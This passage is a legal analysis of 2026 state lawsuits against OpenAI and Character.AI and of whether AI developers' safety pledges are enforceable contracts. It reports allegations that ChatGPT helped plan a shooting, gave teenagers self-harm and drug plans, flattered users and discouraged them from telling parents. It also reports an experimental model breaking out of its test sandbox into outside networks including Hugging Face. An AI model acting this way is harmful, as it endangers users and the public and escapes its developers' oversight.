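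Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would bar minors from open-ended chats and add new age checks. It can use those changes to argue that Kentucky no longer needs an injunction, but they do not address the state's claims for penalties and past profits. The company is now in bankruptcy, where 42 attorneys general are opposing an auction of users' private chats, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

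Lawyers at O'Melveny, writing about Kentucky's case for Bloomberg Law, expected other states to copy it, partly because the private firm representing Kentucky had played a leading role in litigation over opioids and social media. O'Melveny advises companies facing suits like Kentucky's.

### Florida's ten counts against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 in a state court in Highlands County. It wants to hold Altman personally liable. The complaint opens with a screenshot in which OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind", followed by the footnote "Not so", as WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports.

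The Florida Attorney General bases all ten counts on the same 171 paragraphs of facts. Only the first four rest on the consumer-protection statute.

| Count | Legal basis | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| I | Consumer statute: unfairness | OpenAI offered a dangerous product without adequate testing, warnings or age checks |
| II | Consumer statute: unconscionability | Users had to accept fixed terms for a product that OpenAI knew, or should have known, was harmful |
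| III | Consumer statute: deception | OpenAI made false claims about safety, testing and abilities, and kept quiet about dangers |
| IV | Consumer statute: children's privacy | OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without notice to parents or their verifiable consent |
| V and VI | Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI and Altman failed to take reasonable care, and did so recklessly |
| VII and VIII | Strict product liability | ChatGPT has a defective design and lacks adequate warnings |
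| IX | Fraud, against OpenAI only | OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
| X | Public nuisance | The conduct harms public health and safety across Florida |

Count II alleges that OpenAI's practices are unconscionable because they mislead people about safety and leave out adequate safety features. Florida's courts assess unconscionability by looking for contract terms that unreasonably favour one side, and the state does not point to such a term. Its arguments repeat the deception and unfairness claims, so a judge could decide that Count II adds nothing to them.

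Count IV relies on a federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Florida sues under its own statute, which treats a breach of any law against unfair or deceptive practices as a violation, so it can use the federal rules as the standard for a state claim without suing under COPPA itself. The complaint also disclaims any federal claim, which should help Florida keep the case in its own courts.

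COPPA applies to services directed to children and to operators with actual knowledge that they are collecting a child's information. Florida argues that OpenAI must have this knowledge because the press has widely reported that children use ChatGPT. OpenAI can reply that knowing some users are under 13 is different from knowing that a particular user is. The state's argument would be stronger for conversations in which children gave their age, and it alleges that OpenAI has collected such information.

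The other six counts let Florida seek damages for harm that its consumer statute may exclude, but they require the state to prove things that the statute does not. For negligence, the state must show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused harm. One of the state's main examples is the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died. Florida alleges that the gunman asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and how many victims an attack would need to attract national attention, and that ChatGPT answered. Even if the transcripts confirm this, OpenAI can argue that he would have carried out the attack anyway. According to WNYC, Florida is also conducting a separate criminal investigation of the company over the shooting.

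Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. Florida must first persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product. The state calls it a product in the strict liability counts but an "online service", as COPPA requires, in the children's privacy count. A plaintiff may argue inconsistent theories at this stage, but OpenAI will probably cite one description to challenge the other.

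Florida must also show what was wrong with the design. It says OpenAI could have built a chatbot without the harmful features, listened to its scientists' requests for safety testing and kept its safety research teams. The first suggestion is too general for an engineer to act on, and the other two concern how OpenAI ran the company. A specific alternative, such as ending a conversation and alerting a parent when a teenager describes a suicide plan, would give a jury something to compare with the version OpenAI released.

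The fraud count relies on OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." Florida treats this as a claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, although "helps keep teens safe" is arguably a weaker claim. Under the consumer statute, the state could argue from the overall impression the statement leaves on parents, but fraud has stricter requirements. Florida pleads that OpenAI knew "or should have known" that the claim was false, and carelessness is not normally enough for fraud. It also alleges that consumers relied on the statement but names none who did.

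Public nuisance is the claim that best fits injuries to people who never used ChatGPT, such as the shooting victims. Florida defines a nuisance as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health, and it wants OpenAI to help pay to end the nuisance the company allegedly created. That definition could also cover many lawful products that some people misuse, so a judge may want to narrow it. Florida tries to address this problem by tying the nuisance to the wrongdoing alleged in its other nine counts.

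### What Florida knows, and how OpenAI answers

Florida's account of what OpenAI knew centres on GPT-4o, which the company released in 2024. The state alleges that OpenAI brought the launch forward to the day before a Google release and cut months of safety testing to one week. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Florida links the model to several deaths, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who allegedly planned his suicide with ChatGPT's help.

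If Florida can prove that sequence, the proof will help with nearly every count, because it would show carelessness, knowledge and a gap between OpenAI's public statements and its conduct. However, Florida took much of the account from public sources, including an article in *The New Yorker*, former employees' remarks to the press and complaints in private lawsuits. The complaint shows little sign of internal files obtained through an investigative demand. OpenAI's records of the GPT-4o tests would be much better evidence than an unnamed employee's description of the launch party.

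Some of the research in Florida's complaint is also less specific to ChatGPT than it appears. Two of the studies it cites tested several companies' chatbots. One found errors in about 45% of answers about world events, and the other found that chatbots often supported dangerous choices by fictional teenagers. A study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, is more useful to Florida because its researchers posed as teenagers in conversations with ChatGPT itself. They typically received a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. The study shows that ChatGPT could give such answers, but not how often real teenagers receive them.

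According to WNYC, OpenAI responded that it had built protections for minors into its products, including a tool that predicts users' ages, a more protective version for anyone whose age it is unsure of, and monitoring tools for parents. Florida alleges that the free version has no age verification "whatsoever". Both descriptions could be accurate, because predicting a user's age is different from verifying it. How often the tool mistakes children for adults would matter more for the unfairness count, and OpenAI is in the best position to measure that.

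The two sides have a similar disagreement about parental controls. Florida accepts that OpenAI introduced some in September 2025 but complains that a child's account need not be linked to a parent's, and that parents with linked accounts receive alerts only in "limited situations". A parent who does not know that a child has an account will not set up controls for it, so the controls only partly answer the claim that families could not avoid the harm.

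### Why eight states filed separately

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, each in its own state's courts. Their shared central allegation, as Zweifel-Keegan summarises it in *A view from DC*, is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while hurrying its safety testing and allowing harm to minors to spread. Arizona's Kris Mayes is the only Democrat among the eight attorneys general.

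According to Zweifel-Keegan, the states filed separately because they wanted to put the cases before local juries instead of pursuing a joint settlement. Filing separately also lets each state draw on its own statutes, and a defeat in Idaho would not bind a judge in Kansas. But eight offices must each pay for a case against the same well-funded defendant. For now, they share much of their evidence, including chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts, which Zweifel-Keegan describes as limited.

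The states had a recent success against Meta to encourage them. In August 2026, the company agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, which ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar safety measures. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted to work with states on policies for the whole AI industry, "not just one company". Wanting industry-wide policies is not a defence to a claim that OpenAI misled its own customers, though it may be reasonable to ask a legislature for them.

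OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures help OpenAI to show that ChatGPT has benefits, which count in its favour under the federal unfairness test. They are less helpful on harm, because the average could be low even if a small number of teenagers spent hours a day in conversations about suicide. Data on how use varies and what the heaviest users talk about would be more informative.

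The FTC reportedly sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day as the eight filings. Zweifel-Keegan notes that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing.

### Arizona's five theories

Arizona's complaint is a useful guide to the states' theories because it pleads only consumer-protection claims. The Arizona Attorney General's Office describes the case as about deception in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, but two of the five theories that Zweifel-Keegan lists are about unfairness.

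Arizona's most conventional theory is that OpenAI made false statements about ChatGPT's safety, its suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its App Store ratings. An app's age rating is a good target for a deception claim because parents may use it to decide whether to allow a download, and Apple bases it on the developer's answers. Statements about human oversight are harder to judge, since the phrase could mean that staff read every flagged conversation or that they check a sample once a month. Arizona would have to show what consumers understood by it.

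Arizona also alleges that OpenAI hid its use of "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Its examples are sycophancy and anthropomorphism (the chatbot's imitation of a person), which it alleges OpenAI used to make people dependent on ChatGPT. OpenAI can say that it hid nothing, because anyone who tries ChatGPT will notice its friendly manner. Arizona's better argument is that users could not see why OpenAI had chosen that manner or what its tests had shown about the effects.

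In April 2025, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", a phrase that Florida quotes. The admission could help the states show that the company knew about the problem, but it could also help OpenAI argue that it disclosed the problem publicly. Arizona would probably respond that few ordinary users read the disclosure. Arizona's statute requires that a company intend others to rely on its omission, so the state will also want internal documents about why OpenAI didn't disclose the problem sooner.

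Under the unfair-design theory, a state does not have to prove that the developer made a misleading statement. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT is inherently dangerous and addictive and that OpenAI released it without adequate testing or age verification. These allegations closely resemble those in Florida's product-liability counts, but Arizona does not have to prove that ChatGPT is legally a product. Levy reports that Arizona also accuses ChatGPT of encouraging teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discouraging them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. If that is true, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that families could have avoided the harm, because ChatGPT had discouraged the conversations that would have alerted them.

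Arizona pleads unlicensed professional advice as another unfair practice, describing ChatGPT's medical, legal and accounting advice as "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate". The state therefore does not need to show that anyone mistook ChatGPT for a doctor, but it does need evidence of injury. Some of the states' evidence is ambiguous. Florida cites a study in which people who used AI tools misdiagnosed a condition about as often as people who relied on themselves, so by that measure the tools neither improved nor worsened diagnosis.

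Individual answers from the same study are more damaging. Two users described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. OpenAI would have to answer such cases by pointing to people who got useful advice and could not otherwise have afforded a professional.

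A licensing authority may have a simpler case when a chatbot claims to hold a licence. Pennsylvania's Department of State has brought an enforcement action against Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots practised medicine without a licence. The law firm Troutman (2026) reports that some characters claimed to be psychiatrists with Pennsylvania medical licences, which the state can check against its own register. The case is harder when a chatbot gives medical advice but states that it is not a doctor, because the question is then whether the advice itself amounts to practising medicine.

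### The Hugging Face incident and the Iowa-led inquiry

Developers often test whether a model can hack computers by placing it in a sandbox, an isolated system meant to keep it away from real networks. In its remaining theory, Arizona alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its sandboxes, that its models hacked into outside systems as a result, and that the company hid these incidents from consumers.

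The best-known incident occurred in July 2026. According to a coalition of 15 states, an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to several computer networks and then to Hugging Face, in a breach that lasted for days. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says the model operated without adequate safeguards or oversight. Iowa led the coalition, whose members all had Republican attorneys general, and announced the inquiry in August.

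The coalition wrote to OpenAI demanding that it stop all the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed that it could run them responsibly. Alabama went further on 21 August by issuing a subpoena for documents (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The state wants to find out whether OpenAI violated Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer laws.

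Pennsylvania's announcement describes OpenAI as having "released" the model, but the coalition's demand was about tests. This difference could matter in court because a model OpenAI was still testing had not yet reached consumers. Arizona avoids some of the difficulty by suing over what OpenAI failed to tell users of its existing products.

Arizona must still explain why the omission mattered to consumers, since Hugging Face suffered the breach and a test model's behaviour is only indirect evidence about the version of ChatGPT that consumers use. The state's best answer is probably that people give OpenAI sensitive information and would want to know if the company had lost control of its systems. That argument would be stronger if OpenAI had advertised its security. Arizona will also have to say when the concealment took place, because the Hugging Face breach was public by August, two months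 before the suit.

The hacking claims also explain some of the orders the states want. Several states seek injunctions that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI meets specified safeguards, Zweifel-Keegan reports. Arkansas is asking for such a pause and $10,000 per violation, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). Florida had asked its court in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models.

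### What Arkansas, Montana and Iowa add

Arkansas combines claims of deception, negligence, public nuisance and defective design with claims under its Children's and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act. The state alleges that OpenAI broke the act's rules on collecting, using and keeping minors' data, including by collecting personal information for targeted advertising and information that did not fit the context of the service or the company's relationship with the young person.

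Such a claim depends on what data OpenAI collected from minors and why, which should be largely clear from company records. Arkansas does not have to show that ChatGPT gave anyone dangerous advice or that parents misunderstood an advertisement. The words "consistent with the context" are more open to argument. A chatbot may need to remember a teenager's worries to continue the conversation, and OpenAI could say that this is the service the teenager wanted.

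Montana relies on its general consumer privacy law, alleging that OpenAI took minors' data and their precise location without consent. The law also requires companies to get consent for design features that "significantly increase, sustain, or extend" a minor's use of a service. The consent must come from the minor, or from a parent if the minor is legally a child.

Montana can therefore present addictive design as a question of consent. Under the federal unfairness test, Arizona might have to show that the harm from a flattering chatbot outweighs its benefits. Montana would need to prove that a feature significantly increased minors' use and that OpenAI lacked the required consent. OpenAI's average of less than 15 minutes a day does not settle whether the increase was significant, because the statute concerns how much use the feature added. The best evidence would be an internal experiment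 comparing how long teenagers used ChatGPT with and without the feature.

Iowa adds a claim about older people, and its law allows higher penalties for violations against them. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the state accuses OpenAI of targeting seniors and points to events that teach older adults to use AI. These events are evidence that OpenAI wanted older customers, though the company might describe them as a public service. They may also lead a court to read OpenAI's safety claims as an older person would.

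### Texas, California and Oregon

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October 2026 in Collin County. The petition brings one count under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and one under its Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI neither verifies the identity of a minor's supposed parent nor provides the tools the SCOPE Act requires, such as a way for parents to limit the sale of a child's data.

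Much of the rest resembles Florida's complaint, in places word for word. Both states attribute OpenAI's growth to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users", and both allege that the free version has no "gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever". They also share an outside lawyer, Ashley Keller. Because of the copying, the two complaints are not independent evidence that the allegations are true. If OpenAI disproves a shared factual claim in one case, that will also weaken the other state's case.

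Florida wants OpenAI barred from developing new models. Texas asks for a narrower order that would forbid OpenAI from releasing any new model in the state until a court-approved independent evaluator has reviewed its safeguards and agreed to the release.

The Texas suit has also drawn attention for political reasons. Klibanoff (2026) points out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton, the attorney general, filed it while running for the U.S. Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI. OpenAI could use this to question Paxton's motives, but his motives don't affect whether its safety claims were false. Arizona's participation makes it harder to dismiss the wider group of cases as a Republican campaign.

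In November, two more Democratic attorneys general sued. California had been investigating OpenAI's cybersecurity before it filed. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. A nuisance claim does not require an injured ChatGPT customer, so it may suit the risk of hacking better than Arizona's deception claim. But California will have to show that a danger from models under development is serious and immediate enough to count as a nuisance now.

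Oregon's suit, filed on 17 November, is closer to the earlier cases about children. It alleges that OpenAI wilfully violated the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act by presenting ChatGPT as safe for minors. OpenAI requires users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's permission, but Oregon says it often fails to confirm this. The state also criticises a newer version, ChatGPT for Teens, which links a child's account to a parent's. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that, according to the state, users can easily get around the safeguards, and the service did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

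This part of the complaint shows how the argument may change as OpenAI adds protections. In June, Florida could allege that basic controls were missing, but Oregon has to argue that the controls OpenAI now offers do not work as parents would expect, which requires testing the teen version. If the state's tests are sound and repeatable, they could support a stronger deception case than the older chat logs do, because a parent who chooses a version for teenagers is relying on the feature that allegedly fails.

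Oregon is seeking at least $2.035 billion, although its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, told OPB that no specific incident in the state had led to the suit. He cited incidents across the country and a concern that technology was outpacing consumer protection. The suit could still succeed without an incident in Oregon, but the sum is harder to justify as compensation, because Oregonians would need to have lost something.

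## The safety commitments developers have signed and whether they bind as contracts

If a state could enforce a developer's signed safety commitments as a contract, it would only have to show that the company did not do what it promised, without proving that the company misled anyone. As of early December 2026, no state is known to have sued to enforce the White House accord as a contract. Eight states sued OpenAI about two weeks after it signed the accord, but none of their reported claims is for breach of contract. Timing may explain part of this, because the accord had no deadlines when they sued, but the wording of the commitments is a larger obstacle.

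### The eight promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangers, a practice known as red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what each major new model could and could not do. Finally, they agreed to prioritise research on societal risks and to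 build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

A court could easily tell whether a company had published a report on a new model, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether the company had prioritised research.

The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force." Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* warned that such regulations might take a long time to arrive in the United States. The clause does not specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that a state law on frontier AI, such as California's, has already ended some of its promises. The text also describes the commitments as "consistent with existing laws and regulations", which gives a company no basis to claim that they replaced its duties under consumer-protection law.

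The scope of the promises is less clear. Where they mention particular models, they cover only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which they describe as including GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every major model released since then is covered. If it means the day of release, a company slightly behind its competitors could release its best model yet without being bound by the promises. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a version that Nvidia and seven other companies accepted in September 2023, sets the threshold at the company's own most advanced model instead. The promises would then cover a better model from a company behind the frontier, but any company could still release a smaller model outside them.

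### Seoul, May 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to them at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and companies based in France, China and South Korea. Each committed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state the thresholds at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable unless adequately reduced. Each company also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

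That is a stronger promise than any of the eight made in 2023, and the deadline for publishing a framework was clear. But each company chooses its own thresholds. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, if they are open about the change and their reasons. A company that raised a threshold just before releasing a risky model, and explained why, could claim to have kept its promise.

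### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump published it on Truth Social as a two-page document, including a page of signatures. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), a news agency report that quotes much of the text, gives the accord's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

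Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed, but reports differ on the sixth company. webindia123 and Mascellino report that Elon Musk signed for xAI, and *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), also lists xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies. The reports from the time of the signing agree on xAI, so that is more likely to be the name on the document. A state suing on the accord would need to identify the right company, because an executive's signature normally binds only the company he signed for.

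The accord requires four layers of controls and audits. It gave no dates for them, but the companies added some in early December after meeting the administration's AI task force. Stan took the new dates from a statement the White House posted on X.

| Layer | What the companies promised in September | What they added in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack other systems | announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | how strict the standards must be |
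| Internal team | check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | form the team by 31 December 2026 | its size and powers |
| Outside assessment | have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended | hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | when the auditor must finish, and who sees the results |
| Board committee | have independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors | "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | what happens if the committee does not meet |

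The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The accord contains no penalty and assigns no agency to enforce it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but did not mention the FTC. The task force that agreed on the December dates can press the companies to meet them, but the pledges are still voluntary.

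### The case for a voluntary start, and the case against

The signatories presented the accord as a beginning. Duball quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do." Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has argued for slowing down the most advanced AI development, also called it only "a start". Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that safety and innovation do not conflict, because companies earn trust by being safe. Trump doubted that outsiders could inspect such complex models. His adviser David Sacks went further than Amodei, presenting the companies' acceptance of responsibility as an achievement in itself.

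Starting with a voluntary accord has some advantages. Congress is deadlocked on AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological advances had already made the principles in an earlier congressional report obsolete. Six companies that meet regularly can revise a standard in weeks, while a statute might take years to pass and be out of date by then. The accord also leaves room for legislation. A promise now may therefore be better than waiting for a law, but none of these advantages required omitting dates and consequences. The December meeting supplied some of the dates without legislation.

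Critics object mainly that the companies set their own obligations. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues that the accord lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. For example, the accord requires an outside auditor to check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as designed. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm.

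The 2023 commitments drew similar criticism. Fortune (2023) pointed out that some called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. According to a law firm's article in the National Law Review, industry leaders said the commitments matched what the seven companies were already doing.

### Did the signatories intend to be legally bound?

State courts make most American contract law, and they often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's 1981 summary of the rules. But if the United States is a party to the accord, federal law governs under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). Federal judges also consult the Restatement, so the analysis would be much the same.

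Courts judge intent by what people said and did rather than what they privately thought. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Virginia's supreme court enforced the sale of a farm that the owners had agreed to on the back of a restaurant bill, although they insisted it was a joke. Under section 21 of the Restatement, people can make a contract without thinking about its legal consequences, but making clear that they do not want a promise to have legal consequences can prevent a contract from forming.

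A commitment described as "voluntary" can still be a contract, since people enter into contracts voluntarily. The phrase "morally binding" is a bigger problem for a state, because it usually describes a promise that nobody expects a court to enforce. According to Duball, Trump used the phrase while praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". In the English case *Rose and Frank Co. v. Crompton* (1925), three paper companies had honourably pledged themselves to a distribution agreement but stated in it that it was not subject to the courts. The House of Lords held that the agreement was not legally binding. American courts are not bound by that decision, but section 21 would probably lead them to the same result on similar facts.

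The comparison is inexact because the paper companies put their disclaimer in the agreement itself, whereas "morally binding" was Trump's description of the accord to reporters. The accord itself uses firmer language, stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. A state could reasonably argue that the president's description should not release six companies from what they signed.

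The companies would argue that the accord's lack of penalties and the public talk of self-policing show that they took on no legal duties. They would also cite its suggestion that its steps become "laws or regulations" over time, which implies that the steps are not yet legally required. That evidence is fairly weak, because Congress might want to impose on the whole industry what six companies already owed under a contract. Still, a judge would probably conclude that a reasonable observer at the White House that day would not have thought the companies were agreeing to be sued.

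The companies would find it even easier to argue that the 2023 commitments are not binding contracts, because the text describes them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". This implies that binding obligations were still to come.

### What did the companies receive in exchange?

A contract also needs consideration, which is something given in exchange for the promise, though it need not be money. In *Hamer v. Sidway* (1891), New York's highest court enforced an uncle's promise to pay his nephew $5,000 for giving up alcohol, tobacco, swearing and gambling until he was 21. Under section 71 of the Restatement, the person making the promise must have sought something in return, and the other side must have given it in exchange for the promise.

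The reported text of the accord contains no promise by the government, which weakens any argument by a state that the companies made their commitments in exchange for freedom from regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. That general policy is not a promise to these six companies, and Trump could not have promised that Congress would pass no law. The argument is weaker still for the 2023 commitments, because the Biden administration said in the same document that AI would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement."

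The companies' promises to each other are more likely to count as consideration, since one promise can be consideration for another. Google might have agreed to hire an auditor because Meta and OpenAI agreed to do the same, and Huang described the developers as "moving together as one". A court would still need evidence that each company made its promise in return for the others'. The reported text does not make any company's duties depend on whether another performs.

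If the companies did make a contract with each other, they would be the natural parties to enforce it. But a company that sued a competitor for not hiring an auditor would invite questions about its own auditor, and would have difficulty showing how the competitor's failure had harmed it. The attorneys general have more reason to sue, but they would not be parties to the contract.

### Are the terms definite enough?

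Under section 33 of the Restatement, the terms of a contract must be certain enough for a court to decide whether someone broke it and what the remedy should be. In *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981), a lease let the tenant renew at a rent "to be agreed upon", and New York's highest court refused to enforce the renewal because it had no way to set the rent.

"Robust internal controls" has a similar problem. One engineer might consider controls robust if they stop most attempts by a model to escape a test, while another would want proof that no attempt had ever succeeded. A judge could hear experts on industry practice, but the practice is new and the six companies are themselves creating it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes this promise in full, and the wording includes no test or measure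 of success. The part about hacking is more specific. If a model broke into another company's network "in unintended ways", that would be strong evidence against its developer, although the developer could argue that it promised only to put controls in place, and that even good controls sometimes fail.

The promise to hire an outside auditor is much easier to enforce. A judge could check whether the company has an auditor, and could look at payments and past business between the two to decide whether the auditor was independent. The missing deadline would not have made the promise unenforceable, because courts can require a company to act within a reasonable time. The December statement now gives a precise date for the auditor and the internal team. It is weaker on the board committee, because a company can aim to hold a meeting, as promised, and still not hold one.

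Even a clear statement of policy may not be a contract. In *In re Northwest Airlines Privacy Litigation* (2004), passengers sued Northwest for giving their records to NASA despite the privacy policy on its website. A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the contract claim, holding that broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts and noting that the passengers did not claim to have read the policy. Other courts have been more willing to enforce privacy policies, particularly where customers accepted them as part of the terms of service. The accord is more formal than a web page because the executives signed it, but consumers did not accept it when they opened accounts.

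### Who are the parties?

The six companies made the promises, and the clearest candidate for the other party is the United States, because the president also signed. He may have signed to accept the promises for the federal government, or he may have signed as the host of the event. If the United States is a party, the Justice Department would normally bring the suit, but it seems unlikely to do so for an administration that describes the accord as morally binding.

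No state signed the accord, so a state usually cannot enforce it. Likewise, California was not bound by Uber's arbitration agreements because it was not a party to them. *Parens patriae*, which lets a state sue over harm to its residents at large, may give the state standing, but the state still needs a legal right that the company has violated.

### A promise made for somebody else's benefit

Contract law allows some people outside a contract to enforce it. For example, if a buyer promises a seller to pay off the seller's debt to a bank, the bank can usually enforce that promise. Section 302 of the Restatement gives this right to intended beneficiaries but not to incidental ones, who happen to gain from a contract.

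A state would point to the accord's stated purpose, to develop AI safely and "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". But almost every contract with a government is meant to help the public, and courts have been reluctant to let members of the public sue on such contracts. In *Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a company had contracted with a city in New York State to supply water to its fire hydrants. When a warehouse burned down, allegedly because the company had not supplied enough water, the state's highest court held that the warehouse's owner could not sue on the city's contract.

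*Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974) is closer to the accord. Several companies had promised the federal government to train and employ disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles. Residents sued, alleging that the companies had not provided the jobs. California's supreme court ruled against them, even though they belonged to the group the programme was meant to help, because the contracts did not show an intention to let them sue. The accord offers no training or jobs, and it identifies its beneficiaries only as customers and the public.

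In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug companies had signed agreements with the federal government that limited what they could charge certain health clinics. Santa Clara County, a public body that ran some of these clinics, sued over alleged overcharging. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected its claim, mainly because the agreements restated duties in a federal statute that gave clinics no right to sue. That reasoning does not apply to the accord, which restates no statute. But the Court also repeated the general rule that outsiders gain rights under a contract only if the parties intended it. It would be hard to show that the six companies intended to let state attorneys general enforce the accord, since it did not even name a federal enforcer.

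A state could help its case a little by asking only for an order that the developer hire the promised auditor. That request would avoid Section 313 of the Restatement, which generally protects a company that contracts with a government from having to pay members of the public for losses that follow from a breach. The state would still have to show that a valid contract existed and that the parties intended outsiders to be able to enforce it.

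### Promissory estoppel

Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce some promises made without consideration. Under section 90 of the Restatement, the company must have made a promise that it should reasonably have expected to lead someone to act or hold back. Someone must have done so because of the promise, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. The court can limit the remedy, for example to what the other side spent in reliance on the promise. Not every state accepts the doctrine, and Virginia's supreme court has refused to recognise it as a separate claim.

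In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo's website. A Yahoo executive called her and promised to have them removed, but the company did nothing for about two months. A federal appeals court allowed her to pursue a claim based on that promise, but warned that a "general monitoring policy" would not be enough, because the promise must be as clear as an offer of a contract. The accord addresses everyone, and most of its promises concern how the companies run themselves, whereas the Yahoo executive spoke to one person about a particular problem.

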